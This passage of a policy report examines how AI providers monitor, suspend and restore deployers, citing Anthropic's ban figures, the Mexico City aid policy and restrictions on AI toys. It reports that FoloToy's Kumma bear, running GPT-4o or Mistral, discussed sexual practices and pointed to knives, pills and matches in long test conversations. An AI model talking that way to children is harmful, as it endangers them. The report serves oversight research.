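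Some GPTs send users' information to outside services, for example to search a job database. OpenAI requires the builder to link to a privacy policy for each service. *Tracking GPTs Third Party Service* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined the 500 most popular GPTs and reports that OpenAI doesn't review what the links lead to. Of the 109 outside services it lists, 92 had a working link to a policy. Nine links were invalid, including a placeholder the builder had never replaced, and five led only to a company's homepage. The share with working policy links, 84 per cent, is approximate because the paper's totals don't quite agree.

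Medical GPTs did worse. Ogundoyin and colleagues found 170 that could connect to outside services, and only 73 of them (43 per cent) had an accessible privacy policy. However, 62 of the 170 listed no outside domain, and about two-thirds of the other 108 had an accessible policy. Of the 38 policies whose text could be extracted and scored, nearly 70 per cent fell below the researchers' pass mark, often because they didn't explain how the service shares data.

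OpenAI required a privacy policy link because it wanted users to know what would happen to their data. A link is easy to check for, but a builder could supply one that told users nothing. An automatic check could reject dead links and homepages, but somebody would still have to read a sample of the policies.

### What a condition needs to survive two handovers

After two handovers, a condition has reached a company that may never have heard of the developer. It has a better chance of working there if everyone receives the same short text, each company knows whom to contact, and someone can stop a customer that breaks the rule. For the note-drafting tool, the developer could require the platform and the software company to use this clause:

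> A clinician must approve each note before it enters a patient's record. If you supply this tool or its model to another business, you must put this clause in your contract with that business and keep the name and contact details of the person responsible there. You must report any breach you discover to the safety contact named below within two working days. You must be able to suspend any one business you supply without suspending the others.

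The clause is short enough to copy unchanged, so each lawyer in the chain doesn't write a slightly weaker version. The audits of open-source licences show that people fail to pass on even short texts, so the platform should insert the clause automatically when a customer adds a new business to its account. Longer explanations and examples can go on a web page, provided the version that applies is dated and the developer can't change it without notice.

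The named contact lets people report a problem to someone who can fix it. If a nurse tells the software company that a clinic has stopped checking its notes, the company needs to reach the person responsible at that clinic, not a general sales address. Each business only has to keep a list of its own customers, which a five-person company can do in a spreadsheet. The software company therefore does not have to reveal its clients to the platform unless there is a breach.

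The software company should hold the technical control, because its product records the approvals. It could block notes from entering the patient's record until a clinician approves them, and give each clinic a separate access key. If one clinic lets a receptionist approve the notes, the company can suspend that clinic's key without cutting off the others. The platform needs to give the software company a similar key, which it can suspend if the company ignores the breach.

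A company that runs an open-weight model for others can hold this control. If a clinic runs the model itself, any practical pressure has to come from someone it still depends on, such as a funder that has not yet paid the last instalment or a hospital group that can refuse the clinic's notes.

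## Monitoring deployers, sanctioning breaches and restoring access

The company that supplies the note-drafting tool can suspend one clinic without cutting off the others, but someone first has to notice that the clinic has stopped checking its notes. A provider that hosts the model can detect some breaches from the traffic, but others happen entirely inside the deployer's product.

### What a provider can see

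The table uses the health chatbot from earlier sections as its example.

| What reaches the provider | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Requests, including the deployer's standing instructions to the model | Users ask about doses, and the instructions tell the model to answer | Whether the product holds the answer back for a clinician |
| Outputs | The model drafted advice on a dose | Whether a clinician corrected the draft before the user saw it |
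| Volume | Traffic rose from 200 requests a day to 20,000 | Whether the company found new customers or somebody stole its access key |
| End-user identifiers | One person sent most of the flagged requests | Who that person is, and how old |

An end-user identifier is a code that the deployer attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page of its developer documentation, recommends these codes but doesn't require them. It tells deployers to make the code by scrambling an email address or account number, so that OpenAI doesn't receive the original. A company that uses one OpenAI service for text and another for live speech has to send the code to each separately. Without these codes, OpenAI can't easily tell a company that breaks the rules from one with a single abusive user among a thousand.

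Many safeguards leave no trace in the traffic a provider receives. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises deployers to attack their own product before launch, have a person review outputs, require users to log in and give them a way to report problems. Deployers do all of this in their own software and offices. The provider also can't reliably tell users' ages. A talking toy bear, for example, may send the question "Where are the matches?" as plain text, so its wording doesn't show whether a four-year-old or a parent asked it.

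OpenAI can't review past conversations of customers under zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company blocks these customers' suspicious requests one at a time, sometimes partway through the model's answer.

If the deployer rents the model from a cloud platform, the platform may do the filtering. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* describes filters on its Azure platform that check both the user's message and the model's reply. When a filter blocks something, the deployer gets an error that identifies the category, such as violence or self-harm. Customers can change the filter settings, so two companies that rent the same model on Azure may have quite different protection.

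### From a flag to a suspension

OpenAI's procedure depends on the type of risk. For dangerous biology and chemistry, it works roughly like this:

1. A classifier assigns each request a level of risk.
2. If one user looks suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs more checks. The user notices a delay, and gets no answer if the check fails.
3. If a company's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails the company a warning.
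4. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the company loses access to the model.

When OpenAI is highly confident that one user broke the rules, it can block that user's identifier and leave the rest of the product running. It currently has no way to unblock an identifier. A deployer could give a wrongly blocked user a new one, but OpenAI also expects deployers to stop blocked users from returning under new accounts, so the deployer should get OpenAI's written agreement before issuing a new identifier.

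OpenAI acts faster when it suspects hacking. If suspicious activity crosses a threshold, OpenAI may withdraw access temporarily while it reviews the activity. A company that doesn't send identifiers for its individual users can lose access for all of them. If the company does send identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, and it promises in its documentation to provide human review and warnings first. It doesn't promise this to a company that loses access altogether, although that company has far more to lose. OpenAI says it is still calibrating these systems and they may flag legitimate security work. Customers who can't wait for the seven-day restriction to end have to contact support.

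For other breaches of its usage policy, OpenAI can send a warning, suspend the account temporarily or close it permanently. Each notice should contain an appeal link. To appeal, the customer supplies its account details, explains why it thinks the decision was wrong and describes what it has fixed. OpenAI doesn't promise to restore the account, and its help page gives no deadline for a reply. If a harmless request keeps getting blocked, OpenAI asks for the exact error message, the time and the request ID, so a deployer that doesn't log these will have trouble contesting the block.

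A warning is useful only if the deployer can tell what would satisfy the provider. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, an older thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer with 14 days to fix a problem asked whether OpenAI would look at the percentage of requests in breach. Another developer could only suggest rejecting everything that OpenAI's free moderation tool flagged while working on a better solution. That would probably have reduced the number of flags, but it would also have turned away users who had done nothing wrong. A better warning to the health chatbot company might read:

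> Between 3 and 9 May, your chatbot drafted advice on changing a dose in 14 of the 200 answers we read. We have attached the request numbers. Our policy requires a qualified person to approve such advice before the user sees it. Please send us the approval records for these 14 answers by 16 May. If you have no records, switch off answers about doses by that date. The rest of your service can continue.

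The company can check this claim against its own logs and knows exactly what it must do. The provider does not reveal how its classifier works.

### Why review should come before suspension

Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 deployers are breaching its policy, and its classifier flags 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. It will flag 90 deployers that are in breach and 198 that are following the rules. If the provider automatically suspended all 288, more than two-thirds of the suspensions would be mistakes.

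Most flags in this example are wrong because breaches are rare, not because the classifier is bad. The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how many deployers are in breach.

| Deployers in breach | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |

A provider doesn't know which row it is in until people have checked a sample of the flags. A supplier's claim that its classifier is "98 per cent accurate on honest customers" is consistent with every row.

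If staff reviewed all 288 cases and reached the right answer 95 per cent of the time, the provider would suspend about 86 deployers that were in breach and 10 that weren't. It would miss four or five offenders that automatic suspension would have caught, and spare 188 compliant deployers. At two hours a case, the reviews would take 576 hours, or about 14 weeks of one person's work.

A cheaper option is to wait for repeated flags, as OpenAI does in biology and chemistry. If the classifier's mistakes were random, only about 4 of the 198 compliant deployers would be flagged again the following week, compared with 81 of the 90 in breach. But many of the mistakes won't be random. A poison-information service, for example, will trigger a classifier for dangerous chemicals every week for the same innocent reason. Only a person who understands the product can clear a company whose normal work looks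 like a breach.

Review takes time, however, and a deployer that really is in breach can keep causing harm until it ends. Let *H* be the average harm an offender would cause during the review, and *L* the average loss to a compliant deployer if the provider cut it off for that time. Suspending everyone before review prevents 90*H* of harm but causes 198*L* of losses, so it is worth doing only if *H* is more than 2.2 times *L*. That is probably not the case for a chatbot that breaks the provider's rules by taking bets, but it almost certainly is for an account that somebody is using to break into a hospital's network.

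The provider can also make *L* smaller. Blocking one user or one type of request harms a compliant company much less than shutting down its product, so the provider can do it on weaker evidence. That suggests blocking the suspicious requests right away, having a person review the case, and suspending the whole account only if the review confirms the breach. Suspending an account before review makes sense when the harm is severe and immediate, provided that someone reviews the case within hours.

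The reviewer can't always tell from the traffic whether a clinician checked the health chatbot's answers, and may need the chatbot's approval log. The model clause proposed earlier gives the company five working days to send the log, which uses up almost all of a seven-day warning period. A provider that relies on such records should pause the warning period while it waits for them and reads them.

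Deployers should also plan for a mistaken suspension. The health chatbot can store its emergency message in the app itself, so someone who types "chest pain" still sees it if the model stops responding.

### Mistaken bans and fair notice

In 2026 Anthropic revoked the Claude account of Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, a popular tool for running AI agents. Its email to him mentioned "suspicious signals" and a violation of the usage policy. Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours* reports that he complained publicly and got his account back the same day. Anthropic didn't officially explain either decision. Steinberger thought his attempts to get a Claude feature working with OpenClaw had caused the ban.

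The quick reversal limited the damage, but Steinberger is well known and his complaint made the news. A small clinic supplier with the same problem might have waited much longer. Because Anthropic gave no explanation, readers could easily suspect a commercial motive, though there is no evidence of one. Steinberger worked for OpenAI, and Anthropic had just barred tools like OpenClaw from using Claude because of the load on its systems.

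On 28 August 2026, after SpaceX had bought the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw its models from Cursor on 12 November. It said it couldn't be sure that SpaceX would keep to the contract, and alleged that two other companies run by Elon Musk had broken its terms before. OpenAI described the 76 days' notice as the most its agreement allowed, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). A Cursor executive said OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of its users' traffic.

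Long notice was reasonable because OpenAI feared a future breach and didn't claim that Cursor was harming anyone. Long notice would make little sense for a toy that is having sexual conversations with children. A contract can provide in advance for immediate suspension in cases of serious ongoing harm, and for several weeks' notice if the provider is ending access only because it no longer trusts the customer or no longer wants its business.

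### Anthropic's figures on bans and appeals

Klyman found in 2024 that few developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, but Anthropic now publishes some enforcement figures every six months. The figures for early 2026 come from its Transparency Hub, updated in July (Anthropic, 2026), and those for late 2025 come from a PDF issued in January (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded totals.

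| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and appeals rose in proportion. Reversals grew much faster, so an appeal was about three times as likely to succeed in 2026 as in late 2025. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them, and the totals fit both explanations. Some appeals decided in 2026 may also concern bans from 2025.

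The number of people wrongly banned is harder to estimate, because more than 96 per cent of banned accounts never appealed. If Anthropic had made mistakes at the same rate with those accounts as with the ones that appealed, about 1.2 million of its 11.4 million bans would have been wrong. The real figure is probably much lower, since spammers who open hundreds of accounts have little reason to appeal. But some honest users surely gave up or didn't know they could appeal, so the 42,000 reversals probably don't include every mistake.

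None of this shows how Anthropic treats deployers, because its totals combine all accounts banned for breaking its usage policy, consumer terms, commercial terms or rules on which countries it serves. A ban on a student who signs up from an unsupported country counts the same as a ban on a company whose product serves 50,000 people. Almost all of the increase could have come from ordinary chatbot accounts. The totals also leave out warnings and temporary suspensions, which a deployer is more likely to face first.

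Anthropic already breaks down another set of figures more usefully. Of its 15,079 reports of child sexual abuse and exploitation to the American reporting centre in the first half of 2026, it attributes 12,614 to matches with known images and 2,018 to a classifier that looks for new ones. The total is hard to compare with the previous half-year's, which counted pieces of content rather than reports. European law also requires Anthropic to report on moderation and complaints for certain features of Claude.ai, its own chatbot service, but that report doesn't cover companies that build on the API.

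It would help deployers to know how many API customers Anthropic warned, suspended and restored, which rules those customers had broken and how long a typical appeal took. Anthropic could publish this information without naming customers. A company choosing between two providers could then compare the risk of a wrongful suspension, which it can't do now.

### The FoloToy case

FoloToy's talking bear, Kumma, shows what can happen when a provider suspends a deployer without explaining what the deployer must do to regain access. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four AI toys, including Kumma, for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report PIRG published on 13 November 2025. They could fully test only three because the fourth couldn't keep an internet connection. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose a different model on a website.

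In short conversations, Kumma usually gave a little information about a forbidden subject and then tried to change the topic. In conversations that lasted between ten minutes and an hour, its safeguards failed, and it discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up ones the researchers hadn't mentioned. The researchers had introduced the subject and acknowledged that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. OpenAI had admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations.

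When running GPT-4o, the bear also told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. But it gave its detailed instructions for lighting a match while running a model from the French company Mistral. News reports often attributed both failures to OpenAI's model. OpenAI couldn't have seen the Mistral conversation in its own traffic, and suspending FoloToy couldn't remove Mistral's model from the bear.

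Before the suspension, OpenAI told PIRG that it monitored its services for breaches and gave developers tools for detecting harmful content. The sexual conversations passed through OpenAI's machines, so it had a chance to catch them. It has not said publicly whether it had flagged FoloToy before PIRG published its findings. Researchers found the problem by having long conversations with the US$99 bear, as a child might.

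Landymore wrote in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children* that OpenAI confirmed the suspension the day after the report came out. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped all sales and announced a safety audit of its whole range. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN on 19 November that the audit was under way.

FoloToy described the audit as "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules". Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back* dates this statement to a Monday, which would be 24 November, but Bacon (2025), in *AI-powered children’s toys are here, but are they safe?*, puts the announcement on the following Friday. AFP found the bear already back on sale on the Thursday, according to Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale*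 (2025).

FoloToy said it had improved its content moderation and added stronger safety rules to the system that runs its toys. The National (2025) reported in December that PIRG also said the company had changed the bear after its audit. However, neither the AFP nor the CNN report mentions an outside tester or gives test results. A week is very little time to find out whether several models behave well in hour-long conversations, though it is enough to replace a model and add a filter.

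It is also unclear which model FoloToy used afterwards. AFP and MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* both reported that its website named ByteDance's Coze. Around the same time, Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the website where owners choose Kumma's model offered two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1. Despite the headline, Landymore writes only that OpenAI was "seemingly" allowing FoloToy back, and neither company answered his questions. In March 2026, Futurism reported that FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked.

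The reports about Coze and GPT-5.1 don't necessarily conflict. Kumma had offered a choice of models before the suspension, so it could have used Coze by default and listed GPT-5.1 as an alternative. It is unclear how FoloToy could offer GPT-5.1 if OpenAI had cut it off. PIRG suggested that FoloToy's claim might simply be false. Futurism added that FoloToy might have opened another account under a different name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models and described it wrongly. PIRG's sign-up test suggests that opening another account would have been easy. FoloToy could also have bought access through a reseller. There isn't enough public evidence to choose between these explanations.

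OpenAI could probably find out whether FoloToy's bear uses its model by buying one and testing it. An employee could select GPT-5.1 on FoloToy's website, say an invented sentence to the toy and search OpenAI's recent traffic for that sentence. A match would identify the account behind the toy, even if the account belonged to a reseller or was in another company's name. If there were no match, the toy would probably be using a different model, though OpenAI could also miss the sentence if a cloud platform ran the model or the account's messages weren't stored.

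### What a deployer should show before it returns

A provider in OpenAI's position should ask for four things before it restores access. The table applies them to a toymaker like FoloToy.

| Requirement | Evidence | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause found | The failed conversations repeated with one change at a time: a new model, new instructions, an added filter | The toymaker replaces the model, but its own instructions caused half the problem |
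| Fix tested by someone else | Hour-long conversations on every model the owner can choose, with questions that the toymaker hasn't seen | The toy passes because its maker prepared it for the test |
| Monitoring agreed | An account marked as a children's product, an identifier for each toy and stricter classifiers | The next failure also goes unnoticed until a consumer group buys the toy |
| Reasons published | The rule broken, what changed, the date of return and the model now in use | Parents can't tell whether the bear on sale is the one that failed |

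The tests would be the most expensive part. At thirty one-hour conversations per model, a bear with five models would need 150 hours of testing. FoloToy might reasonably offer only one model, which would also make the toy easier to monitor. The provider should choose the tester, or at least approve the choice, because a laboratory that depends on the toymaker for its next job has a reason to be lenient. If the toymaker pays, the provider should agree on the cost with it beforehand.

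Closer monitoring means the provider reads more of what children say to their toys, so it should last for a fixed period, perhaps three months, and parents should know about it before they switch the toy on. The identifier can be a scrambled serial number, so that the provider can recognise a toy that keeps producing bad answers but does not learn the child's name.

Deployers may object to publication because it reminds customers of the scandal. If a deployer quickly fixes the problem after a private warning, the provider can reasonably withhold the company's name. The provider has a stronger reason to name it when families have already bought the product, because they need to know whether theirs is safe. Providers worried that publication will help others evade their classifiers can name the rule and the fix without revealing what triggered the flag.

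The provider should have a deadline too. If it promises a decision within ten working days of receiving the test results, the toymaker can work out whether it has enough money to wait. The provider can then restore access in stages, starting with a few hundred bears. If the provider refuses to consider any evidence, the toymaker gains nothing with that provider by repairing the product and may as well look for another model.

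## Checking whether risk moves elsewhere

When a suspended toymaker switches to another provider's model, it no longer appears in the first provider's records. The first provider has one fewer customer in breach and may count that as a success, although the toy is still talking to children. Finding out whether a condition reduced harm requires tracking what deployers do after they leave.

### Five ways out

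| Route | Example | What the original supplier notices |
|---|---|---|
| Another provider | A health chatbot company moves to a provider whose policy doesn't mention medical advice | Traffic stops |
| An open-weight model | A firm with its own engineers runs a downloaded model | Traffic stops |
| Another funder | A research group declines a grant and looks for private money | A refusal, or no application |
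| Another country | A company withdraws its product where a rule applies and sells it elsewhere | Perhaps nothing, if the company keeps its account |
| An undeclared account | A suspended deployer returns under another name or through a reseller | A new customer that seems unrelated |

A deployer that uses an open-weight model has the least supervision, because no provider sees the traffic and the licence terms are often lost as the model is passed on. Whether a deployer can switch to one depends on its product. The maker of a talking bear needs only a model that can hold a simple conversation, so it can switch before open-weight models match the best closed ones. A firm that looks for flaws in banking software may lose customers if it switches to a weaker model.

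Some deployers leave for reasons unrelated to the condition, such as switching to a cheaper supplier. Others close or drop the risky feature, which doesn't move the risk elsewhere. A provider that sees only that traffic has stopped can't tell these cases apart.

### When a condition does more harm than good

Let *h0* be the average harm per deployer before the condition. Afterwards, deployers that comply cause an average harm of *h1*, and those that leave cause *h2*. If *s* is the share that leave, the average harm afterwards is:

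(1 − *s*) × *h1* + *s* × *h2*

The condition helps if this is less than *h0*. Suppose, for illustration, that *h0* is 10, *h1* is 4 and *h2* is 16.

| Share that leave | Harm afterwards | Compared with 10 before |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | Better |
| 20% | 6.4 | Better |
| 50% | 10.0 | No change |
| 60% | 11.2 | Worse |

With these numbers, the condition reduces harm only if fewer than half of the deployers leave. More generally, if leavers cause more harm than compliers, the condition breaks even when the share of deployers who leave is (*h0* − *h1*) / (*h2* − *h1*). If leavers cause no more harm than the average deployer did before, the condition reduces harm as long as anyone complies.

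A deployer may cause more harm after leaving because its new supplier monitors less, or because it changes the model in a hurry and doesn't repeat its tests. But *h2* can also be high because the worst deployers leave. Suppose 80 out of 100 deployers cause 5 units of harm each and the other 20 cause 30 each, for an average of 10. The 80 accept the condition and improve to 4, while the 20 leave and still cause 30 each. The provider's remaining customers now average 4, so the provider could claim to have cut harm by 60 per cent. Across all 100 deployers, average harm has fallen from 10 to 9.2, or 8 per cent.

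The formula also treats every deployer as equal in size. If a deployer holds 1 per cent of the accounts but serves half of all users, counting accounts greatly understates the effect of its departure. Calculating *s* from users or conversations is usually better than calculating it from accounts.

### The Mexico City policy

The strongest measurements of a grant condition's side effects come from health aid. The Mexico City policy, announced in 1984, bars American aid to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion as a method of family planning, even if they pay for that work with other money. Republican presidents have imposed it and Democratic presidents have lifted it. It originally applied to family-planning aid, then expanded in 2017 to most global health aid. KFF's *The Mexico City Policy* (2017, updated February 2026) describes its latest extension, to most non-military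 foreign aid. The new rules took effect on 26 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *State Department Issues Final Rule Implementing "Mexico City Policy"* (2026).

Many of the organisations that refuse the condition also supply contraceptives. If they lose American money and have to reduce their services, more women may have unwanted pregnancies, and the condition could then increase the number of abortions.

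Bendavid, Avila and Miller (2011), in *United States aid policy and induced abortion in sub-Saharan Africa*, tested this with surveys of 261,116 women in 20 African countries, covering 1994 to 2008. President George W. Bush restored the policy in 2001. The researchers divided the countries into two groups by how much American family-planning aid they had received per person before then, and compared how abortions changed in each. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows for lasting differences between countries and for trends that affect them all.

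The odds of an abortion rose by a factor of 2.55 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.76 to 3.71) in the high-aid countries relative to the others, or 9.9 extra abortions per 10,000 women per year. With a different source of aid data, the factor fell to 1.82. There was no statistically significant effect when aid was measured as the exact amount per person instead of by dividing countries into two groups.

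The underlying data are limited. The surveys recorded terminated pregnancies, and the researchers had to use women's answers about contraception, marriage and whether they wanted the child to infer which were induced abortions. They found only one abortion in Benin in 2004 this way. Zambia, one of the high-aid countries, had no data from before 2002, so the researchers couldn't measure what changed there when the policy returned.

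*United States Aid Policy and Induced Abortion in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Brooks, Bendavid and Miller, 2019) extended the comparison to 743,691 women in 26 countries and added the years after President Obama lifted the policy in 2009. While the policy was in force, abortions in the countries most exposed to it rose by 4.8 per 10,000 women per year, or about 40 per cent, relative to the less exposed countries. By the same comparison, use of modern contraception fell by 13.5 per cent and pregnancies rose by 12 per cent.

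In absolute terms, the increase in abortions is about half the earlier estimate, but the evidence for it is more convincing. Brooks, Bendavid and Miller, in *How US government restrictions on foreign aid for abortion services backfired*, point out that any other cause would have to track the policy's changes and affect the countries that relied most on American aid. Still, the study covers only one reinstatement and one repeal of the policy, so coincidence is harder to rule out than it would be after ten changes.

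### Objections to the studies

In The Christian Post's *The flaws in a study of abortion rates*, Michael New, a scholar who opposes abortion, criticises the 2019 study. The study had no abortion data for 170 of the 520 combinations of country and year, and some of its figures are implausible, such as a 72-fold rise in Ghana between 1996 and 1997. He also notes that contraceptive use rose after the policy returned in 2001, and that reported abortions rose after Obama lifted it.

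The criticism of the data is fair and makes the exact size of the effect doubtful. The point about trends is weaker, because the study compares groups of countries, and contraceptive use can rise everywhere while rising more slowly where clinics lose their funding. Brooks and colleagues also simulated under-reporting and concluded that it had not meaningfully biased their results. They argue that if the policy made women more reluctant to report abortions, the true increase was larger than their estimate.

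Another objection is that the policy moves aid to other organisations without reducing the total. C-Fam, an advocacy group that defends the policy, argues this in *Critics Question New Study Asserting U.S. Policy Increases Abortion in Africa*. The evidence on the total conflicts. New says aid per person rose slightly after 2001, while *The impacts of the global gag rule on global health*, a review of the research, cites an estimate that family-planning aid fell by 3 to 6 per cent in the Bush years.

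*US Presidential Party switches are mirrored in global maternal mortality* (Bhalotra, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference over four decades. Family-planning aid was 48 per cent higher on average under Democratic presidents. The paper also estimates that a switch to a Republican president raises maternal deaths by 10.5 per cent in the countries that rely most on this aid. That figure combines the effects of the condition and of giving less money. The mortality data are also partly modelled, which smooths out short-term changes.

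Supporters can also argue that the policy shouldn't be judged by the number of abortions. USAID's *Review of the Implementation of the Protecting Life in Global Health Assistance*, a report on the 2017 version of the policy, says the policy's purpose is to prevent taxpayers from subsidising abortion. By that standard, the policy succeeds whenever an organisation that provides abortions goes without American money. Similarly, an AI provider may not want its model inside a toy that talks to children about sex. That is a legitimate reason for a condition, but the provider should give that reason and not claim that children are safer.

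### Few refusals, large gaps

C-Fam is right that few organisations refused. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, counted 54 refusals by September 2018, seven by direct recipients and 47 by organisations those recipients funded. According to GAO's *Global Health Assistance* (2020), the refusals affected about $153 million of the roughly $12 billion subject to the policy, or 1.3 per cent. Two organisations, Marie Stopes International and the International Planned Parenthood Federation, accounted for about half of the $153 million. Their projects included mobile clinics for rural areas with few other services.

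Even a small share of organizations leaving can therefore cause noticeable harm if they serve people whom nobody else reaches. USAID, then the main American aid agency, found that 31 of the 47 indirect recipients had delivered health care, and 12 of those 31 reported a gap or disruption. The agencies didn't know how many indirect recipients they had, so they couldn't calculate what share had refused. An AI provider that sells through resellers would have the same problem.

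GAO's *International Family Planning Assistance* (2022) reports that in the places it examined, USAID and its partners eventually found new organisations to fill most of the gaps. A study that measured *h2* only in the first months would have overstated the lasting harm.

Organisations that accepted the condition caused problems too. GAO found that some of them stopped services that the policy allowed, because they were confused or afraid of breaking the rules. After the policy ended in 2021, some still avoided working with organisations that had refused the condition. *Impact of the Trump Administration's Expanded Global Gag Rule Policy* (Sully, Shiferaw and colleagues, 2022) followed a group of health facilities in Ethiopia from 2017 to 2020. The share that offered family planning through mobile visits fell by 13.1 percentage points after the policy took effect. This was a before-and-after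 comparison, so other changes in those years may explain part of the fall. The finding is still a reason to check what compliant deployers have stopped doing, since excessive caution can raise *h1*.

### What carries over to AI

The African evidence doesn't show that AI deployers will move to less careful suppliers. The organisations that refused American money mostly failed to replace it, and Brooks and colleagues attribute the rise in abortions to the service cuts that followed. An AI deployer that refuses a provider's condition may replace the model within days and keep serving all its users. The risk to those users is different, because the product could continue with weaker safeguards.

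The closer comparison is between the women in these studies and a deployer's users. When contraception became harder to get, some women apparently had abortions instead. If a health chatbot stops answering questions about doses because its maker can't afford a clinician, some users will call a pharmacist, and others will ask a general chatbot or guess. The maker has complied and its own chatbot causes less harm, but the total harm depends on what those users do next. A provider could find out by having the chatbot ask a sample of them a day later where they got their answer.

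Bendavid and colleagues' method applies to AI better than their results do. They could compare countries because some depended on American aid much more than others. A provider could compare deployers that use only its models with deployers that already use several providers and can leave easily. It could also introduce a condition for half of its customers, chosen at random, and for the rest three months later. The difference in departures between the two groups would show how many left because of the condition. Delaying a rule against serious and immediate harm in this way would be a bad idea, because the rule would not apply to half of the customers for another three months.

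AI researchers have no equivalent of the household surveys, which reached women whether or not their local clinic had accepted American money. A provider's logs cover only the deployers that stayed with it.

### The evidence on AI deployers that leave

The studies of AI conditions described so far didn't measure harm among deployers that left. Some builders republished their GPTs after OpenAI removed them, but the evidence doesn't show how many users followed them. The reports that FoloToy changed models didn't include test results.

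Amazon's restrictions on AI toys have produced some direct evidence of displacement. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026) reports that the American television station WSB-TV found new listings appearing as Amazon removed unapproved toys. Some seemed to be aimed at children but were in adult categories, where they might avoid the extra checks. This shows that displacement can begin at once, but not how many sellers moved or how their toys behaved, so it gives no value for *s* or *h2*.

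A provider could estimate both for its own customers. It would list every company with a health chatbot on its API that was subject to the new condition, along with each one's test results from before the condition began. Six months later, it would check which chatbots from companies that had left were still available. It would then ask those chatbots the same 100 questions as before and multiply the failure rate by their estimated number of users.

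Checking 30 former customers would take about 100 hours of a clinician's time, based on the earlier estimate of a little over three hours per test. The provider has little commercial reason to pay for this, because the results could show that its condition made matters worse. A funder or consumer group would be a more natural sponsor, but it would need the provider's list of former customers.

### How shops and states close exits for AI toys

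If a shop refuses to sell an AI toy, the toymaker can't avoid the refusal by changing the model. In late 2026, several American retailers and two states began to restrict AI toys, partly in response to tests by journalists and consumer groups.

Amazon announced on 2 December that brands need its approval to sell AI toys and must meet additional safety and privacy requirements. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children's AI toys and tightens rules for sellers*, the rule covers toys that use generative AI to respond to a child's voice, text or drawings. It also closes two obvious loopholes by covering toys whose AI can be switched off, and products labelled for ages 14 and over if the maker designs or markets them for younger children.

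By then Amazon had removed products from eight brands, including Miko, GoLabs and Alilo, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers*. AI companions for adults remained on sale, which may explain why some sellers used the adult categories.

EconoTimes, citing The Independent, reports that Walmart and Macy's had decided about two weeks earlier to stop selling certain AI toys. WPXI's *Amazon pulls AI toys until proven safe* (2026) links only the Alilo toy to the two retailers, so their decisions look narrower than Amazon's.

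On 24 November, New York's governor signed a five-year ban. TechRadar's *There are toys out there that could be harmful to your children* describes it as covering manufacture, distribution and sale. It takes effect after 90 days, on 22 February 2027, which is too late for the 2026 Christmas season. WPXI gives the maximum fine as $15,000 per violation per day. California has also adopted a temporary restriction, according to IBTimes UK.

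| Who acts | Exit that closes | Exit that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A model provider suspends the toymaker | Continued use of that provider's models | Another model, or an undeclared account |
| Amazon requires approval | A change of model, for toys sold on Amazon | Other shops, or a listing in the wrong category |
| Walmart and Macy's drop certain toys | Sale of those toys in their shops | Other toys, and other shops |
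| New York bans sales | Sale through any shop in the state | Sale in other states |

These measures work better together. On the illustrative figures, a provider acting alone might lose 60 per cent of its toymakers and raise average harm to 11.2. If the main shops demanded the same safeguards, leaving would be less attractive. If only 20 per cent left, average harm would fall to 6.4. Those that left might be the worst offenders, but their average harm would have to rise from 16 to 34 before the condition stopped helping.

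Each gatekeeper can also reach toys that the others can't. A shop has no control over a bear that a family bought last year, but if the bear still sends its conversations to a provider's model, the provider can cut it off. On 23 November, more than 155 groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay, asking them to suspend sales of AI chatbot toys and to notify and refund families who had already bought one. IBTimes UK reports that after 2 December campaigners were still urging eBay to follow Amazon, so a toymaker that could no longer sell on Amazon still had another large marketplace to try.

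A ban and an approval rule give toymakers different incentives. Amazon's rule gives a company a reason to repair its toy, because it can then apply to return. New York's ban is harder to escape within the state, but it also keeps out toys that pass every test. Amazon's approval is only as reliable as the evidence it is based on. The coalition had asked for independent safety tests before sales resumed, but Amazon didn't promise any in its public statement.

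AI toys would be a good subject for the first proper study of displacement. In October 2026 the campaigners counted more than 50 of them on Amazon's American site and 28 on its British one. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, tested five popular toys with more than 600 prompts, and all five failed.

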